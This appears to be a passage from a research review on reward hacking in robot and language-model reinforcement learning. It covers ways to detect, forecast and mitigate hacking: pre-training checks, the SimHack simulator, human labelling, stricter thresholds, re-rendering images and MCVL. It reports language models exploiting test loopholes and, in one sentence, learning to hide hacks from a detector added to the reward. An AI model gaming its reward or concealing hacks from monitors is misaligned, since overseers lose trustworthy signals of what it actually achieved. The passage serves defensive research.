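The comparison is with the average over all attempts in the drawer task, and with successes in the stacking task. The table shows the five studies the check flagged. The last column gives the percentage-point rise in wrong-object failures beyond any change seen when training with a true reward.

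| Task and evaluator | Average score of wrong-object failures | Average score of the attempts they could replace | Extra wrong-object failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drawer, Robometer | 0.61 | 0.32 | 9.2 |
| Drawer, RoboReward-8B | 0.95 | 0.79 | 9.7 |
| Drawer, Robometer's recipe | 0.70 | 0.63 | 9.2 |
| Second drawer layout, Robometer | 0.70 | 0.34 | 5.3 |
| Stacking, decoy in the lower position, Robometer | 0.67 | 0.55 | 68.8 |

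In the other four studies, the check flagged nothing and training produced no extra wrong-object failures. All nine predictions were therefore correct, including the seven made before training. The nine studies cover only two tasks, so they are not nine independent tests.

The check predicts the direction of the change better than its size. Robometer's recipe has a gap of 0.07 between the two averages, but it produced as many extra failures as Robometer alone, which has a gap of 0.29. The gap is still more informative than a ranking test. In the drawer experiments where the policy could choose only among 24 fixed noise sequences, the gap had a correlation of 0.80 with the change in wrong-object failures, compared with 0.10 for Robometer's ability to rank successes above those failures.

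The check requires 120 to 512 labelled attempts, compared with 5,040 attempts for one training run. If there is no simulator to supply the labels, a person can label the attempts by watching the videos.

The main weakness is that someone has to think of the failure in advance. The failure also has to occur often enough to appear in the sample, and even 512 attempts would miss a one-in-a-thousand failure about 60% of the time. Under strong optimisation, a few very high scores can matter more than the average. Watching the highest-scoring attempts, whatever their labels, would help with all of these problems, although it can't reveal behaviour that the policy hasn't yet tried.

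A flag doesn't correct the evaluator's error, and gentler training only makes the policy exploit that error more slowly. In the drawer runs, wrong-object failures kept increasing as the policy moved further from its starting point.

### Forecasting when hacking takes over

Engineers may decide to train with a flawed reward because they can't find or fix every flaw. In *SimHack*, Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026) try to predict how long such training can run before reward hacking dominates. They trained language models to write code, using automatic tests with known loopholes as the reward. These tests are ordinary programs, but the method could in principle work with a learned evaluator too.

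For each programming problem, their simulator stores the probabilities that the model will solve it correctly, hack the reward or do something else. It draws a batch of imaginary answers from these probabilities and then updates them. In simplified form, the update is:

new probabilities ∝ α × old probabilities + β

α strengthens or weakens each existing behaviour, and β allows new behaviour to appear. Both depend on the batch. Answers to one problem can change the probabilities for another, for example when a model learns a trick on one problem and uses it elsewhere. The researchers fit the rules for α and β to a few real training runs and then simulate a planned run many times.

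Here, the onset of hacking means the first training step at which at least half of the answers are hacks. The simulator was fitted to ten runs with a model of 0.6 billion parameters, then used to predict the onset for eight untried training set-ups with a model of 4 billion. The predicted median onset was off by 11.3% on average, and its rank correlation with the true order of the set-ups was 0.85. Five real runs of each set-up predicted further runs less well, with an error of 23.5% and a correlation of 0.67. The onset varies a lot between runs, so five may be too few, while the simulator can produce a hundred with little compute.

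A model that hacked more often at the start did not always reach the onset sooner. Generating more answers per problem and ordering the problems from easy to hard each made the onset earlier. The researchers used the simulator to find an order that let training run 96.6% longer before the onset. This gives the model more time to learn the intended skill but does not remove the loophole.

The forecast also depends on a detector that can recognise hacks, and on reference runs in the same training environment. If a larger model finds a hack that never occurred in those runs, or that the detector misses, the simulator can't include it.

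### Asking a person about the highest scores

A person can correct a success classifier during training by labelling a few of the robot's own images. Singh and colleagues had a person label the highest-scoring images. They compared four ways to train the classifier on a physical arm, starting from 80 success images per task. The table shows success rates over 10 trials.

| Method | Pushing a mug | Draping cloth | Shelving a book |
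|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed classifier | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| VICE | 0% | 100% | 60% |
| Questions only | 60% | 100% | 0% |
| VICE with questions | 100% | 100% | 100% |

VICE already treats every image from the robot's rollouts as a failure, so a "no" answer adds nothing to its training data. The combined method's gain must therefore come from the "yes" answers, which add images of the robot's own successes to the success examples. These images probably also counteract VICE's tendency to lower the score for successes once the robot starts to achieve them.

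The mug task needed 25 questions in about 90 minutes of training, and the book task needed 75 in about three hours. Each answer can correct an error in the classifier, because retraining lowers the score of that image and similar ones. But the robot has to reach a misleading state before anyone can ask about it, and it may find another before the next question. The person also has to be able to judge success from a single image.

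The same approach would probably have exposed Robometer's error on the drawers, because most of the attempts that Robometer scored highest on the second layout were failures involving the wrong object.

### A stricter threshold

When an evaluator only filters attempts, raising its threshold is a simple way to reject more false successes. Guo, Lee and colleagues (*VLAW*, 2026) improved a robot policy by training it on successful attempts, some real and some imagined by a world model. They used a vision-language model to decide which imagined attempts had succeeded. When they asked it for a yes-or-no answer, it accepted too many failures, so they switched to accepting an attempt only if it gave "yes" a probability above 0.8.

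They compared the two rules on 40 attempts that people had labelled:

| Rule | Successes accepted | Successes missed | Failures accepted | Failures rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers "yes" | 15 | 7 | 8 | 10 |
| Probability of "yes" above 0.8 | 10 | 12 | 2 | 16 |

The stricter rule reduced the share of failures among the accepted attempts from 35% to 17%, but it missed more than half of the real successes. That loss is acceptable when imagined attempts are easy to generate, and the researchers generated 500 per task in each round. After two rounds, the policy's average success rate on five kinds of task had risen from 46% to 87%, compared with 75% for a policy trained only on real successes. The researchers didn't train a policy with the looser rule, so it isn't clear how much the threshold contributed.

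A stricter threshold removes only errors that score below it, so it wouldn't fix Robometer's mistake on the drawers. Even when the threshold helps at first, further training can reinforce the failures that still pass it.

*Intrinsic Robot Rewarding* (2026) describes setting the threshold to accept a chosen share of held-out successful attempts, then measuring false positives on separate failures and near misses. The near misses are essential because a threshold that accepts most real successes, as Robometer's did on the drawers, may accept an even larger share of failures involving the wrong object.

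*The Dark Side of Rich Rewards* (2024) combines a calibrated threshold with a one-time reward. Earlier methods kept rewarding the agent, up to a cap, while its score stayed above the threshold. With a one-time reward, an agent that finds a false success can't collect more by staying there, but it can still learn to seek out that single reward.

### Combining evaluators

Several evaluators may make different mistakes, so disagreement between them can be a warning that a score is unreliable. Suppose the gripper hides the closed drawer in an image, and three evaluators score the image 0.9, 0.9 and 0.2. The average is 0.67, but a cautious rule that takes the lowest score gives 0.2. Luo and colleagues cite Coste and colleagues (2024), who used ensembles of evaluators to make training more cautious when the reward is uncertain.

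An ensemble can't detect an error that all of its members share. Robometer and RoboReward-8B gave wrong-object failures average scores of 0.61 and 0.95, so averaging the two models' scores would give 0.78. The combined score would average about 0.56 over all attempts, so the check before training would still flag the combination. Taking the lower of the two scores probably wouldn't help either, because it would usually be Robometer's. Running two large models on every attempt would also take more compute than running one.

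*TOPReward* (2026) asks one model the same question in several ways and combines the scores, which requires no extra training. On 150 successful and 129 failed robot attempts, its largest version had an AUROC of 0.965, compared with 0.930 for Robometer. In RRM-Bench-1K, however, a smaller version picked the most complete attempt less often than chance. The two tests may have used different forms of the score, so the results don't directly contradict each other, but a high AUROC on one set of attempts evidently didn't guarantee good performance on the other.

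### Changing what the evaluator sees

Some errors come from the images given to the model rather than from the model itself. In *Harnessing VLM in Embodied RL*, Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) give a vision-language model an image of the start, an image of success and one frame from the attempt. Adding the success image raised the model's accuracy from 42% to 100% on a task that involved closing a tap. The choice of frame also mattered. The model judged every frame correctly when the arm was close to its position in an expert's video, but recognised only 20% of the successes when the arm was far from that position.

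Their method therefore compares every frame with generated images of success and shows the model only the closest match. It needs a few expert videos to adapt the image generator to each task. This selection avoids frames in which the arm blocks the view, but it could hide the fact that the robot later undid its success. If the robot closes the tap and then knocks it open again, the closest match may come from when the tap was closed, and the attempt may still earn the reward.

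For the drawer, Luo and colleagues first tried some simpler repairs. They subtracted the score for "open the top drawer" from the score for the real instruction, but wrong-object failures still ranked above successes. They also tried giving no reward whenever an object not named in the instruction had moved, but many good attempts then lost their reward because the arm often nudges the other drawers while opening the middle one.

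Re-rendering worked much better. After each simulated attempt, the code copies the simulator's state and puts every object that the instruction doesn't name back in its starting position. It then re-renders the images and gives them to the same evaluator. If the arm pulled the upper drawer, the new images show that drawer where it started and the middle one still closed, so the attempt no longer looks like progress.

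This lowered Robometer's average score for wrong-object failures from 0.61 to 0.19, below the new overall average of 0.27. Training then raised success on the drawer task by 14.1 points and wrong-object failures by 1.9, almost the same as training with the simulator's completion signal. In the stacking arrangement where wrong stacks had risen to 69%, training with re-rendered images eliminated wrong stacks and raised success from 19% to 82%. Re-rendering the images without moving the objects back didn't help, so the benefit came from moving them back.

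On the physical arm, the resulting policies also opened the wrong drawer less often, in 10.8% of trials compared with 24.2% for policies trained with ordinary Robometer scores. The success rates were about the same.

Re-rendering removes the reward for moving the wrong object and requires no change to the evaluator. It needs a simulator that can reset individual objects and a list of the objects that the instruction names. It also hides side effects from the evaluator, so an arm that drags out the upper drawer while opening the middle one loses no reward. If the robot has to move an obstacle first, putting the obstacle back could produce an image of an impossible scene.

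Another repair adds a second evaluator trained on labelled outcomes. On the second drawer layout, Luo and colleagues multiplied Robometer's score by the output of a small success classifier trained on 384 labelled attempts. Success rose by 15.5 points, compared with 8.4 with Robometer alone. The share of attempts that pulled the upper drawer out by more than 20 mm rose by 2.1 points, compared with 6.6 with Robometer alone. The labels came from the simulator, but a person could label a few hundred attempts. To correct the original evaluator, the researchers recommend training it on hard negatives, which are examples of a robot performing the right action on the wrong object.

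### Rejecting suspicious experience

All these repairs change the evaluator or its input, but a training algorithm can also avoid learning from rewards that would teach the policy the wrong behavior. *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* (Opryshko, Jain and Gilitschenski, 2026) proposes MCVL, which tests new experience before adding it to the training data.

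MCVL learns its own reward model and value function from data without reward hacking. When the reward for a new step differs clearly from the model's prediction, the code makes two temporary copies of the agent. One trains for a short time with the new step and the other trains without it. The code then runs both copies and estimates the return of each with the current reward model and value function, held fixed:

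estimated return = predicted rewards for n steps + γⁿ × estimated value afterwards

If the copy trained with the new step has the lower estimated return, the code discards the step and resets the episode.

In one test, an agent has to move a box upwards, but a faulty button gives an extra 5 points. The best way to collect those points moves the box down. The copy that learns from the button presses it repeatedly. The current estimator was trained to score moving the box up highly, so it scores that behaviour lower, and MCVL discards the experience. In another version, pressing the button doesn't interfere with moving the box, and MCVL accepts the experience.

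The researchers tested MCVL in four small grid worlds and three simulated robot tasks, with ten runs each. Ordinary agents learned to hack the reward, while agents with MCVL did about as well as agents trained on the true reward. Unlike RIFT, MCVL doesn't need to keep the policy close to a trusted one.

If the estimated return of each copy is within ε of its true return, accepting a step is also guaranteed to give a true return at most 2ε lower than rejecting it would. The worst case is an estimate that is ε too high for one copy and ε too low for the other. The guarantee covers only a single decision, so small losses from many decisions could add up.

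MCVL takes a lot of compute because every check requires two short training runs and several test rollouts. It also relies on clean starting data. The researchers collected this data in versions of the grid worlds where hacking was impossible, while random behaviour was enough for the robot tasks because it rarely triggered the faults.

The drawer task would be much harder. The starting policy already opened the wrong drawer, the upper one, fairly often. A reward model trained on Robometer's scores would learn to reward that too, so MCVL would not reject further attempts to open it. MCVL can block an exploit that conflicts with what the agent has already learned, but it can't correct an error present from the start.

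### Measuring outcomes outside the reward

Luo and colleagues recommend tracking the policy's behaviour with measurements that are not used in the reward. In their experiments, the simulator recorded which drawer had moved, and Robometer never received this information. The success rate alone would not have revealed the wrong-object failures, because it rose along with them.

Keeping these measurements separate matters because training also pushes the policy to score well on anything that becomes part of the reward. Deng and colleagues note that adding a hacking detector to a language model's reward can lead the model to hide its hacks from the detector.

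If people have to label the outcomes, a small sample may not be enough. With 50 attempts before training and 50 after, the rise in wrong-object failures from 14% to 25% could easily be due to chance. With 512 of each, as in the drawer experiments, the same rise would be more than four times the standard error. The measurement also covers only what somebody chose to count. An engineer can use it to decide when to stop training or repair the evaluator, but it doesn't change what the policy learns in the meantime.

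### Running past the stopping signal

An evaluator that ends episodes can also hide its own mistakes, because when it wrongly predicts failure, the episode stops before it can succeed. Engineers can measure how often this happens by letting a random share of episodes continue after the stopping signal. Precog-RM's forced completions and Li and colleagues' test of ESPO both revealed mistakes of this kind.

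Suppose one in nine of the attempts a termination classifier stops would have succeeded. If 100 randomly chosen attempts are allowed to continue past the stop, the estimated rate will typically be within about three percentage points of the true rate. The choice has to be random because otherwise the sample may miss the evaluator's most confident mistakes.

The extra steps could change the agent's incentives if they earned reward. To avoid this, the training code can calculate the reward as if the episode had stopped at the signal, as Luo and colleagues did when they tested Robometer's recipe.

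Continuing the attempt is less important for catching false detections of success, because a person can often see from the last image that the wrong drawer is open. It is still useful for checking whether the right drawer stays open. In either case, the sample only helps people find errors, and fixing them requires retraining the evaluator on the completed attempts or changing its threshold.

The number of extra steps depends on how early the evaluator stops the episode. In the drawer task, the success test typically fired near the end of a successful attempt, so finishing those episodes would take only a few more steps. A language-model agent that stops after 10 of 100 turns would need another 90. Some stops also have to be final. If the signal means the arm is about to hit the cabinet, an engineer can let the episode continue in a simulator but not on the real robot.
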